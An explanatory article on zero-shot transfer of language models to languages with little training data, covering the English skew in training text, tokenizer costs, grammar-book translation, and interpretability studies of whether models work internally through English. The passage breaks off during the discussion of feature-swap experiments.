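# Zero-shot transfer of language models to untrained languages and the biases carried over from dominant languages

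## What does it mean to use a model in a language it was not trained on?

Zero-shot transfer is the use of a language model for a task in a language in which it had no training examples of that task. Suppose a developer trains a model to summarise news using only English articles and summaries, and someone then gives it an article in Yoruba. English is the source language, in which the model learned the task, and Yoruba is the target language, in which someone then uses it. The model will usually produce a Yoruba summary despite having had none to learn from, and the summary may even be good. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (Stap, 2025) defines the broader term, cross-lingual transfer, as the ability of a multilingual model to apply what it has learned from one language to another.

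### How developers train a model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection, most of it from the web. The model predicts what comes next in a passage, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the next prediction slightly better. The text doesn't need labels, so it can be in any language. The model predicts text in tokens, which can be as short as one byte or as long as a whole word. Developers now measure their collections in trillions of tokens, and most models need more tokens per word for other languages than for English.

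A model that has only been pretrained can continue a passage but makes a poor assistant. Fine-tuning trains it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as articles paired with summaries, instructions paired with good answers, or pairs of answers where people have said which they prefer. Technical reports often call all of this work "post-training".

### Two senses of "untrained"

A language can be missing from either stage of training, pretraining or fine-tuning. In the classic research setting, the pretraining text includes Yoruba but the fine-tuning examples are all in English. The model has learned some Yoruba and something about summarising, and has to combine them. The task is harder when the pretraining text also contained little or no Yoruba, because the model then has to summarise in a language it has hardly seen. A few thousand Yoruba summaries might be enough to fix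 the first model, but the second needs Yoruba text in bulk, and there may not be enough of it.

Current models fall between these cases. Apertus, an open model from a group of Swiss universities and research centres, was trained on an unusually large number of languages. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that pretraining included text from 1,811 languages and post-training covered 149. For more than 1,600 languages, the training data therefore includes text but no examples of how to behave as an assistant. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists only eight supported languages for Meta's Llama 3, including Hindi and Thai, and notes that the underlying model was trained on a broader collection. Meta did not optimise or safety-tune the model for the others, so anyone who uses Llama 3 in Dutch relies at least partly on transfer.

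### How uneven the training text is

Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, is still the usual example because Meta published a breakdown of its training text by language. *MEXA* (2024) reproduces this breakdown, in which 89.70% of the text was English and 8.38% was in no identifiable language, part of it program code. German came next with 0.17%, and Korean had 0.06%. These figures are estimates because an automatic classifier labeled the text, though nobody would expect a better classifier to change the overall proportions much. For Llama 3.1, released a year later, Guo, Conia and colleagues cite a declared non-English share of 8% in *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?* (2024).

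Both figures are now dated, and newer disclosed mixes are less lopsided. Apertus devotes about 40% of its 15 trillion tokens to languages other than English. *MrBERT* (2026), which describes a model that analyses text rather than writing it, gives a full token count for each language. English has 4.12 trillion of the 6.11 trillion tokens, or about 67%. Spanish has 524 billion and Irish 0.6 billion, so there are more than six thousand English tokens for every Irish one.

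Percentages can also make a language's training data look scarcer than it is. Eight per cent of 15 trillion tokens is still 1.2 trillion. *UberWeb* (2026) estimates that Llama 3.2, with 8% multilingual text, learned from roughly 100 billion tokens in each of seven languages. A small multilingual share of a huge collection can be plenty for French, but it helps Yoruba only if it includes Yoruba text.

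For most models, outsiders have to guess the mix of languages in the training data. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda (2026) had each model write 100,000 passages without a prompt, ran a language classifier over the output, and used the resulting mix of languages as an estimate of the mix in the training data. They also sampled Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages from which developers draw much of their training text.

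| Collection or model | English | Largest other language | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 43.0% | Russian, 9.8% | sample |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 89.7% | German, 0.17% | published by Meta |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 92.3% | Chinese, 2.6% | estimate |
| Gemma 3 (2025) | 74.9% | Spanish, 6.2% | estimate |
| Qwen 3 (2025) | 73.4% | Chinese, 22.8% | estimate |

The estimates deserve some caution. Takase and Honda checked their method against Llama 2's published figures and obtained rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80 for two sizes of the model, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. This shows that the method puts languages in roughly the right order, but not that the 73.4% estimate is accurate to the nearest five points.

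Still, the gap between 43% and the figures below it is too large to be an artefact, so the skew towards English arises in two stages. The web itself leans towards English, and Common Crawl acknowledges that its own archive does too. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026) reports that English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, and that languages of poorer countries are scarce online even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers. Developers then select text from the web, and their selection leans further towards English.

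Developers are unlikely to provide firmer numbers. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) audited the documentation of 41 model releases with publicly available weights and found that only two met the criterion for reporting language composition. Llama 2 met it, but Llama 3.1 no longer did. None of the 14 fully open releases met it, including Apertus, although outsiders could in principle calculate each language's share from the open data.

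### Resource classes

A language's share of one model's training text is a poor guide to how much training data exists in that language. To measure that, researchers commonly use a scale from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), which sorts nearly 2,500 languages into six classes. The paper counts labelled datasets in two large catalogues and uses Wikipedia pages as the measure of unlabelled text.

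| Class | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Cherokee, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | Zulu, Irish | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | Indonesian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | Russian, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | English, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

In the lowest class, Dahalo, a language of Kenya, had virtually no text that a model could learn from. English, in the highest class, has abundant text and labelled data. The number of speakers does not reliably predict a language's class. Bhojpuri has about 50 million speakers and is in class 1, while Irish has a tiny fraction of that number and is in a higher class. Joshi and colleagues compare two unnamed official languages, one with 29 million native speakers and 2 million Wikipedia articles, the other with 18 million native speakers and 5,500 articles. "Low-resource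 language" therefore means a language with little digital text or labelled data, however many people speak it. A dominant language is one that makes up a large share of the training text.

The scale is six years old, and its lower end has shifted. Classes 1 to 5 hold fewer than 300 languages, so Joshi and colleagues either placed at least 1,500 of the 1,811 languages in Apertus in class 0 or did not list them. The amount of usable text behind each language label is uncertain, because automatic identification is weakest for the rarest languages. The tool that labels pages for Common Crawl recognises 160 languages and mislabels or misses the rest. Common Crawl has since released *CommonLID* (2026), a benchmark covering 109 languages that tests how well such tools work on web text.

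### Why a language is rarely wholly absent

A count of a model's training languages can also miss languages that nobody meant to include. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, examined text collections that their makers presented as English. They ran a language classifier over every line of each collection, or over a 14% sample of the largest, and then read 200 of the flagged lines from each by hand. The collections each contained between 300,000 and an estimated 406 million tokens of other languages. The highest figure is for C4, the training text of Google's T5 model, even though a classifier was supposed to have removed everything but English from it.

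Non-English text made up only 0.22% of the training data for T5 and 0.78% for RoBERTa, another English model of the same period, but this still amounted to many tokens. RoBERTa's training data contained about 40 million tokens of Spanish, 38 million of German and, because of one news collection, more Albanian than either. RoBERTa tended to be better at labelling nouns, verbs and other parts of speech in languages that had more text in its training data (a rank correlation of 0.59 to 0.67). Similarity to English was a weaker predictor.

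Blevins and Zettlemoyer conclude that such models are not performing zero-shot transfer. That is fair if "zero-shot" means that the language was absent from pretraining. But a model fine-tuned on English summaries and tested on German ones is still zero-shot in the other sense, because it had no German examples of the task. Their evidence is also only a correlation, since they did not retrain a model on purely English text, and it comes from a task that involves no writing. Yoruba does not appear in their list of languages with at least 10,000 tokens in any one collection, which is about a dozen news articles. Either there was less Yoruba than that or the classifier failed to recognise it, and in both cases the leaked text that helps German does little for Yoruba.

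Training text can even contain examples of the task by accident. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, could translate although nobody had deliberately given it translations. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, looked for translations in its training text. They split the text into stretches of up to 2,048 tokens, used a tool that labels the language of each token to find stretches that mixed English with another language, and then matched sentences of similar meaning within them. About 1.4% of the stretches were bilingual, and 0.34% contained at least one translated sentence pair. They found over 30 million pairs across 44 languages, and even the language with the fewest had thousands. The true total must be higher, because the search covered only those languages and only pairs with English.

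Unlike Blevins and Zettlemoyer, Briakou and colleagues also tested for cause, by training smaller models with and without the translation pairs. At one billion parameters, removing the pairs lowered the quality of translation from well-resourced languages into English by 7.4 points of BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with a human translation. At eight billion, the loss was 2 to 3 points in several conditions. Accidental translations therefore help models translate, but the effect shrinks as models grow, and nobody has measured it at PaLM's full size. Yoruba was not among the 44 languages, so whether it appears in PaLM's training text is unknown.

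A language can be more or less absent from a model's pretraining data, and its absence is usually assumed. "Untrained language" is best understood to mean a language that is absent, or nearly absent, from a named stage of training.

### What can go wrong with the summary

A user who asks for a summary in Yoruba may get one in English, or one that starts in Yoruba and switches to another language. Output that is wholly or partly in a language the user did not ask for is called language confusion. It doesn't necessarily mean that the model can't write in the requested language. When Briakou and colleagues asked PaLM to translate out of English with the usual prompt, it wrote in the requested language only 69.1% of the time on average. When they wrote the name of each language in that language ("Français" for "French"), the figure rose to 97.2%.

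If the summary does come out in Yoruba, it may be less detailed or less accurate than an English summary of the same story. The quality gap is the difference in measured quality between a model's output in a dominant language and its output in the target language. This gap is only as reliable as the measure used, and a measure that works in English may not work in Yoruba.

A complete and accurate summary can still read oddly. Text translated by people or machines differs statistically from native writing, for example in sentence patterns borrowed from the original, and linguists call these differences translationese. Guo and colleagues think they appear in a model's output both because the model's phrasing comes mostly from English and because much of its training text in other languages was translated from English.

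Imported bias is a bias in the target language that arises from training on other languages. It may be social, such as a stereotype about women or a religious group, or cultural, such as describing a naming ceremony as if it were a christening. Because the definition includes a cause, calling a bias imported requires evidence that it came from another language. A stereotype in a Yoruba summary, for example, may come from Yoruba text, since Yoruba writers have prejudices of their own.

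Multiple-choice tests, the easiest way to compare languages, hide most of these faults. A model that only selects an option can't answer in the wrong language, write stilted prose or add assumptions about the people in the question. It can do all three in generation tasks, such as summarizing, translating and replying, where it has to choose every word. Research can easily leave this out. *Getting More from Less* (2024) found that requiring answers in a language other than English significantly affected performance, and concluded that writing in a language is a separate challenge from understanding it. Because the study focused on understanding, its models answered in English unless otherwise stated.

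Free text also has to be collected in large amounts. Guo and colleagues point out that an unusual word or construction may seem natural in a single answer and becomes suspicious only when it recurs across many answers.

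## Why can a model use a language it has hardly seen?

Nobody designed language models to learn a task in English and then do it in Yoruba. Researchers came across this ability in multilingual BERT, a text-analysis model that Google released in 2018. Google trained it on Wikipedia articles in 104 languages by hiding some of the words and having the model fill them in. The articles had no language labels, and nothing in the training linked a sentence to its translation.

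Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How Multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, fine-tuned multilingual BERT to label parts of speech in one language and then tested it in another. Accuracy stayed above 80% for every pairing of English, German, Spanish and Italian. A model fine-tuned only on Urdu labelled 91% of Hindi words correctly. This is harder to explain because, although the two languages are close relatives, Urdu uses the Arabic script and Hindi uses Devanagari, so the model had never seen a labelled word in Devanagari. Accuracy fell to 49% when the model was fine-tuned in English and tested in Japanese. Wu and Dredze (2019), in *Beto, Bentz, Becas*, fine-tuned multilingual BERT in English on five tasks and tested it across 39 languages. It was competitive with the best methods built specifically for such transfer.

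One early explanation was that text shared between languages acts as an anchor. "Berlin" and "2019" look the same in English and German, and a model that learns what surrounds them in both languages might use them to match up the rest of the vocabulary. Wu and Dredze found better transfer to languages that shared more word pieces with English, which supports this explanation, but Pires and colleagues found that the model could still recognise names across languages with almost no word pieces in common.

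### Swapping the vocabulary under a frozen network

Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2020) tested the anchor idea directly in *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*. Their experiment depends on a division inside the model. The first part is a table of embeddings, which assigns each token in the vocabulary a list of numbers. The rest, the body, is a stack of layers that combines those lists to work out what each token means in its context. The body never receives letters or words, only lists of numbers, so in principle someone can replace the table and leave the body alone. They did this in four steps:

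1. They pretrained a model on English text only.
2. They froze the body, replaced the English table with an empty one for a second language, and trained only the new table to fill in hidden words in text in that language.
3. They put the English table back and fine-tuned the body on an English task, this time with the table frozen.
4. They swapped in the second language's table and ran the test in that language.

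The body was never trained on the second language, and the second language's table was never trained on the task. The combination was still competitive with multilingual BERT on standard classification tests and on a new set of questions about short passages.

It works because the training algorithm can't change the body in the second step. If the second language is Spanish, the algorithm can reduce errors only by adjusting the numbers for each Spanish word, over many sentences, until the frozen body handles them well. If the body has learned from English how animals, verbs of motion and their subjects fit together, the best numbers for "perro" will be ones the body can treat much as it treats those for "dog". When fine-tuning later changes how the body handles "dog", the change applies to "perro" too.

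Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared vocabulary or training on both languages at once. *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* (K, Wang and colleagues, 2020) provides further evidence from a "fake English", made by replacing every character in English text with a different one. The text kept its grammar and meaning but shared no word pieces with any real language. Transfer from fake English was almost as good as from real English.

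This result has two limits. English collections usually contain some text in other languages, as Blevins and Zettlemoyer showed, so the body may have been trained on a little Spanish. That seems unlikely to explain the whole effect, but it could explain part of it. The experiment also gave the second language plenty of text and its own vocabulary, so shared words could still help a language that has neither.

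The languages do have to share the part of the network that handles meaning and structure. Stap measured this sharing in translation models by comparing the representations, or internal numbers, that sentences in different languages produce. Joint training improved translation more when the representations were more similar. Stap then added a term to the training objective that pushed the representations of matching sentences closer together, and translation from low-resource languages improved substantially. This is stronger evidence than the correlation alone. The number of training sentences available in several languages was the best predictor of similar representations, ahead of how closely related the languages were.

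### From labelling words to following instructions

Multilingual BERT labels text but doesn't write it. In *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2023) extended the question to models that follow instructions. They fine-tuned BLOOM, an open model deliberately pretrained on 46 languages, on a large set of tasks phrased as instructions. Fine-tuning on English tasks alone improved the model at the same kinds of task in other pretraining languages, and using tasks in many languages improved it further.

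The model also solved tasks in languages that nobody had intentionally included at either stage of training. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that it had learned skills that don't depend on a particular task or language. That fits the embedding experiment, but stray text in those languages would also help, and the results don't show how much each contributed. Most of the tests were multiple-choice, so they provide little evidence of how well the model writes.

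### What predicts success

The amount of pretraining text in the target language is the most consistent predictor of transfer, though it matters more for some tasks than for others. *From Zero to Hero* (Lauscher et al., 2020) found that similarity to the source language predicted transfer well for labelling parts of speech and analysing sentence structure. For tasks that depend on meaning, such as answering questions about a passage, the amount of pretraining text in the target language was the better predictor. A model can apparently borrow word order from a related language, but it has to learn what words mean from text that contains them. The Yoruba summary is therefore likely to be difficult, since summarising depends on meaning.

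A language's script can determine whether a model's knowledge of a related language helps at all. *When Being Unseen from mBERT is just the Beginning* (Muller, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2021) studied languages absent from multilingual BERT's pretraining. The model could handle some of them after a little further training but failed almost completely on others, including Uyghur, a Turkic language usually written in Arabic script. When the researchers rewrote the Uyghur text in Latin letters, the script of Turkish, performance rose sharply. The language and the amount of text had not changed, so the script must have been keeping the model from using what it knew of Turkish.

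Shared vocabulary helps here but was unnecessary in the embedding experiment, probably because the amount of text differs. With plenty of Spanish text, a model can learn the position of every Spanish word from the words around it, but a little Uyghur text isn't enough for this, so recognisable Turkish words help a lot.

Model size matters too, because languages share the network's limited capacity. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2020) named this problem "the curse of multilinguality" in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*. When they added pretraining languages to a model of fixed size, low-resource languages benefited at first, but eventually performance fell for all languages. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, average accuracy dropped from 71.8% with seven languages to 67.7% with a hundred. The decline was smaller in larger models.

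In *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 small models in some 250 languages to measure how much adding text in other languages helps or harms performance in a given language. For a low-resource language, a moderate amount of text in other languages helped as much as having up to 33% more text of its own. The benefit depended mainly on similar sentence structure, and shared vocabulary added little. Performance in high-resource languages consistently fell when other languages were added. Because the models were tiny by current standards, the findings are better evidence of a trade-off than of how much a large model loses.

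### Which languages help each other

The largest study of the trade-off is *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025). It covers 774 training runs, with models from 10 million to 8 billion parameters and more than 400 training languages. It also estimates how much training on one language helps or hinders learning another, with 1,444 scores across 38 languages.

Many of the results are what a linguist would expect. Indonesian helps Malay, Swedish and German help Norwegian, and Hebrew helps Arabic. A shared script or language family was the strongest predictor of a benefit. However, the most widely helpful languages were English, French and Spanish, which help many unrelated languages. Longpre and colleagues attribute this to the quality, quantity and variety of the text available in them. If they are right, part of English's value as a training language comes from the text on the English-language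 web rather than from the language itself. The benefits are also often one-way, so a language that gains from another may not help it in return.

*ATLAS* also estimates that doubling the number of languages without losing quality requires a model about 1.18 times as large and 1.66 times as much training text in total. Each language then gets 83% (1.66 / 2) of the text it had before, and what the model learns from the other languages makes up for the missing 17%. On this estimate, the curse is real but easy to avoid for anyone already training a large model. However, the study measures quality by how well a model predicts text, and better prediction doesn't guarantee a summary that a Yoruba reader would accept.

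### How text becomes tokens

Before a model can process text, software called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, and it cuts some languages into much smaller pieces than others. Developers usually build the tokenizer's vocabulary by starting with single bytes, the units in which computers store text. They then repeatedly find the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a large collection of text and merge it into a new token. According to a teaching guide from the University of New Mexico, thousands of these merges produce a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, which then stays fixed. Sequences that were rare in the collection never become tokens, so the tokenizer represents them byte by byte.

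When the text a tokenizer is trained on is mostly English, its merges produce whole English words. Amharic, the most widely used official language of Ethiopia, is split into more tokens because its words are too rare to be merged often and its script needs three bytes per character, compared with one for an English letter. An Amharic character that was never merged can therefore take three tokens, while a common seven-letter English word takes one.

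In an example from CLEAR, a research alliance on language equity in AI, one sentence takes 13 tokens in English, 26 in Malayalam and 78 in Amharic. Its wider study found that even among the 20 languages most used online, the language needing the most tokens used 1.5 to 5 times as many as the one needing the fewest, depending on the model. Across 200 languages, the ratio reached 17 in one model, according to IT之家's *新研究称AI模型使用成本受不同语种影响，Token消耗量最高可相差17倍* (2026), a Chinese account of a story by the news site Rest of World.

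Other measurements for Amharic agree fairly well with that sentence. Camara's *Inherited Weights* (2026) counted tokens in 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, in 31 languages and with seven tokenizers from 2023 and 2024. *The African Language Tax* (2026) measured African languages on commercial models, including GPT-5. *M-GATE* (2026) compared tokenizers by developer and found that the choice of tokenizer matters as much as the language. For a single language, switching tokenizers could change the number of tokens by a factor of four to six.

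| Language | Tokenizer | Tokens relative to English | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malayalam | not specified | 2 | CLEAR, one sentence |
| Amharic | not specified | 6 | CLEAR, one sentence |
| Amharic | newest commercial one tested | 6.8 | Camara |
| Amharic | GPT-5 | 7.4 | *The African Language Tax* |
| Amharic | older ones | up to 10 | Camara |
| Khmer | Mistral, NVIDIA | about 13 | *M-GATE* |
| Most expensive script tested | Google | at most 3.4 | *M-GATE* |

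Ratios like these can mislead because they use English on the same tokenizer as the baseline. *M-GATE* gives the example of Claude 4.7 and 4.8, whose tokenizer encodes only 3.1 characters of English per token, compared with 4.2 to 4.8 for most others. This makes the ratios for other languages look better, even though text in those languages is no cheaper to process. The number of Khmer tokens is therefore a better guide to the price of processing Khmer than its ratio to English.

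Scarce data only partly explains why some languages need more tokens than others for the same content. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (Arnett, 2025) trained about 7,000 tokenizers for 97 languages, each on a single language, and found these differences even with equal amounts of text and equal vocabulary sizes. Giving every language a larger vocabulary did not close the gaps, but choosing a suitable size for each language reduced them considerably, as did allowing tokens to span the space between words. Some of the inequality therefore comes from design choices that suit English, and developers could change those choices without collecting more text.

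Related languages help with tokenization, as they do in training. Asturian, a small Romance language of northern Spain, is missing from Common Crawl's data, yet IT之家 reports that it benefits from the Latin alphabet and from tokens the tokenizer learned from languages such as Italian. Camara found that a vocabulary built from Portuguese text beat every global tokenizer for 11 of 13 Latin-script languages of the Global South, and cut the excess by about 24% for Guarani and Quechua. Neither is related to Portuguese, so the gain may come from spelling conventions and loanwords. A vocabulary built from another language would do little for Amharic, because very few other languages use its script.

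### What the extra tokens cost

Developers of commercial models charge by the token, so at CLEAR's ratio an Amharic speaker pays six times as much as an English speaker for the same question and answer. The context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once, is also measured in tokens. A window of 120,000 tokens would hold only as much content in Amharic as 20,000 tokens would in English. In the worst case that *The African Language Tax* measured, speakers had 11% of the usable context that English speakers have. A co-founder of an Indian investment fund, quoted by IT之家, gives the example of a tutor, who has to remember a pupil's earlier mistakes. In some languages that history soon fills the window.

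Extra tokens also take more time to process. *To Each Language Its Tokenizer* (2026) compared existing tokenizers with ones built for a single language, timing models of different sizes on the same kind of hardware. In a model with 30 billion parameters, the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 3 produced 1.61 times as many tokens for Telugu as a dedicated Telugu tokenizer did, and processing took 1.73 times as long. For Sinhala, it took 1.92 times as long. The study did not measure energy, but a longer run on the same hardware generally uses more electricity. The timings also cover only the reading of text. When a model writes, it produces tokens one after another, so each extra token lengthens a user's wait for an answer in a language such as Amharic.

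One remedy is a very large vocabulary that gives every language enough tokens, but this slows the model, which has to score the whole vocabulary each time it picks the next token. In the same study, a vocabulary of 387,000 tokens made small models about 58% slower than a dedicated tokenizer did. At 30 billion parameters, the slowdown was only about 7%. Fairer tokenizers are therefore more practical for large models than for the small ones that people run on their own machines.

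Fine-tuning does not solve this problem. Camara points out that an adapted model normally inherits the original model's vocabulary, so a company that fine-tunes an English-centred model on Amharic still pays for the extra tokens that Amharic text requires.

Splitting words into many tokens may also make answers worse, but the evidence is less clear. *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that models answered multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages less accurately when the language needed more tokens per word. Splitting could plausibly cause this, since a model that receives a word as a dozen fragments has to assemble it before it can use what it knows. But languages with many tokens per word also tend to have little training text, which would itself lower accuracy, and the paper presents the link as a correlation. Its main analysis also left out Amharic as too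 unlike the other languages. In the 2025 preprint of *The Token Tax*, models that reason before answering scored 8 to 12 points higher on the African languages than models that don't. Both kinds of model read equally fragmented text, so reasoning can make up for at least part of any harm the splitting does.

### Languages a model has never seen

All the transfer described so far relies on some text in the target language. Even the embedding experiment needed enough Spanish to fill a table of embeddings. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested translation with almost no such text. They chose Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers in eastern Indonesia and almost no presence on the web. Instead of further training, the model received Kalamang material in its prompt, drawn from a linguist's grammar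 of several hundred pages, a word list, and a few hundred sentences with translations.

The researchers scored the translations with chrF, which measures how many short runs of letters a translation shares with a human one, on a scale of 0 to 100. The best model scored 44.7 from Kalamang into English and 45.8 in the other direction. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. The gap is wider for translation into Kalamang, where the model can't rely on its fluency in English. A year later, Google reported in *Gemini 1.5* (2024) that a newer model, with a context window long enough to hold the whole book, translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied it.

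*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the models had applied the rules in the grammar book or learned from its translated example sentences. It compared a model given only the explanations with one given only the examples. Almost all of the improvement came from the examples, and the same was true for Nepali and Guarani. A small conventional translation model, fine-tuned on the example sentences, did about as well as the large model with the book.

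Grammatical information did help with judging whether a sentence was well formed and with labeling its parts. For translation, Aycock and colleagues conclude that people documenting a language should focus on collecting translated sentences.

That advice may depend on how a model receives the rules. *Read it in Two Steps* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested models on Zhuang, a language of southern China, and separated finding the relevant rule from applying it. Finding the rule was the main obstacle. Models could apply simple rules when given them but struggled with complicated ones, and rewriting the rules as short computer programs raised translation scores by 13.1%. So a model can make some use of explicit grammar, but giving it a whole grammar book is a poor way to supply the rules. The Kalamang results also come from models of 2023 and 2024. Newer models reason at far greater length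 before they answer, which applying a rule requires, so their results could well be different.

For many languages, nobody has measured what current models can do. One example is Oshiwambo, a group of closely related Bantu varieties that about half of Namibian households speak at home. Two of them, Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, have a written standard. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (Küpers, 2026) found that Google Translate, DeepL and Microsoft Translator do not list either one, and that the main open translation models do not include them. The leading chatbots still produce plausible-looking Oshiwambo on request. Their pretraining data probably included some, but no published test shows whether what they write is correct.

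Küpers's paper proposes such a test but contains no results. It describes 600 English sentences with translations by native speakers, about 30% of them adapted from questions Namibians asked a WhatsApp assistant. One planned experiment would look for transfer in two open translation models that support several other Bantu languages but not Oshiwambo. Küpers will have them translate into the closest relative of Oshiwambo they support, such as Tswana, and check whether real Oshiwambo words or word forms appear in the output. He expects low scores.

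## Does the model work through English internally?

If languages share the part of a network that handles meaning, and most of the training text was English, that part may lie closer to English than to any other language. People often make the stronger claim that a model "thinks in English" and translates at the end. That would explain many faults with a single cause. A Yoruba summary that began as English inside the model might come out in English, read like a translation or carry American assumptions. The claim is hard to check because a model handles only lists of numbers between its first and last layers.

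### Decoding a middle layer

In Llama 2, each token has an internal state, a list of numbers that every layer adjusts without changing its length. The largest version has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per token. After the last layer, the model multiplies the state *h* by a fixed table *U* to get a score for each of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary. It then converts the scores to probabilities, each proportional to *e* raised to the power of the token's score.

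Because the state has the same length at every layer, a researcher can apply this final step early. A blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced this technique, called the logit lens, in 2020. A logit is a token's score before it is converted to a probability. For example, the researcher can take the state at layer 50, treat it as if it came from layer 80, and read off the most probable token. The result is roughly what the model would write if the remaining layers did nothing.

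Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the logit lens to Llama 2. One of their prompts lists four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by the French word "fleur" and a blank for its translation. The last layer correctly gives "花". In the middle layers, the lens gives "flower", although the prompt contains no English.

To repeat this on a larger scale, they needed words that clearly belong to one language, unlike "an", which is common in English, French and German text. They chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary and have single-token English translations. The model had to translate into these words, repeat them, or use them to fill a gap in a sentence. In translation and gap-filling, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers.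 The English word's probability then rose sharply, and the Chinese word overtook it near the end. All three sizes of Llama 2 followed this pattern, and results for German, French and Russian were consistent with it.

For translation into Chinese by the largest model, Wendler and colleagues distinguish three phases:

| Layers | Entropy | Token energy | Leading language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | none |
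| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises to 30% | Chinese |

Entropy measures how widely the lens spreads its probability across tokens. It would be about 15 bits if all 32,000 tokens were equally likely, and it is close to that in the first 40 layers, so the lens reveals almost nothing there. Token energy measures how closely the state lines up with the output-token directions, relative to how closely those directions line up with one another.

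Wendler and colleagues are cautious because token energy is low in the middle phase. Most of the state there doesn't affect the next token, so the lens doesn't detect it. That part may hold the context, or the fact that the answer should be in Chinese. They therefore suggest that the middle layers work with concepts, and that these lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because the model was trained on so much more English. On this view, "flower" is the nearest label for what the model has computed, and the model never translates "fleur" into English as a separate step.

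Tokenization may also contribute. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of Chinese rose at least as early as that of English. In the other languages, where fewer of the test words were single tokens, English usually rose first. A language with few whole-word tokens may therefore look more dependent on English through the lens.

### Changing the state instead of reading it

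In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) studied whole sentences instead of single words. When Llama 3.1 continued a French sentence about a boat, "eau", "lac" and "soleil" appeared in the middle layers as "water", "lake" and "sun", but the grammatical words "du" and "le" did not appear in English first. They then had each of four models write 720 sentences and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared inside the model first. It often did for nouns and verbs, but in Llama 3.1 and Aya-23, a model that the company Cohere built for 23 languages, it rarely did for prepositions and articles.

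The share of words that appeared in English first also varied by model. For Mandarin, it was 71% in Gemma 2, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama 3.1 and 41% in Aya-23. Schut and colleagues suggest that more multilingual training and larger size both reduce the share. Size can't be the whole explanation, since the Aya-23 model they tested has half as many parameters as the Llama 3.1 model.

Decoding is limited as evidence because the lens translates every state into some token, even if the state doesn't correspond to a word, and the later layers may never use the part that resembles "water". To find out whether they do, a researcher has to change the state and see whether the output changes.

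Steering does this by adding a list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's state as it writes. To make a model write about love, for example, a researcher records its state for text about love and for text about hate, then subtracts the second from the first to get the vector *v*. At a chosen layer, the researcher replaces the state *h* with *h* + γ*v*, where γ sets the strength of the steering.

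Schut and colleagues built vectors for topics such as animals from example sentences in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. They applied each vector while the model was writing in one of these languages, and counted a success if the target word appeared and the text did not become repetitive or nonsensical. Vectors built from English sentences generally worked best, even better than those built from sentences in the output language.

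This shows that the later layers use what the English vector contains, which decoding alone can't show. Schut and colleagues argue that if the middle layers were neutral between languages, vectors from every language would work about equally well. But that assumes the model extracts the idea of an animal equally well from every language. A model trained on far more English could produce a cleaner vector from English sentences even if the idea is shared across languages. The result therefore rules out separate representations for each language, but the model could still be either working through English or using shared concepts.

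Another of their experiments fits better with the idea that languages share concepts inside the model. They blended a model's internal state for "the capital of Canada" with its state for the same phrase in Dutch. Across such pairs, accuracy stayed between the accuracies for the two languages, so blending mostly changed the language of the answer and left the fact intact. The models still tended to answer in English.

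### Shared concepts that lean towards English

In a 2025 article on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers described how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. They split the model's internal activity into features, recurring patterns that respond to something recognisable, such as size or a request for an opposite. Of the 27 features they grouped as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts. Other features tracked the language of the prompt and helped turn the shared idea of largeness into a French or Chinese word.

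The researchers then swapped features to test this account:

- They replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", taken from an English prompt. The model gave a suitable synonym in each language.
- They replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", again from English. The model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.
- They replaced the features that identify the language of the prompt. The answer changed language, but its meaning stayed the same.

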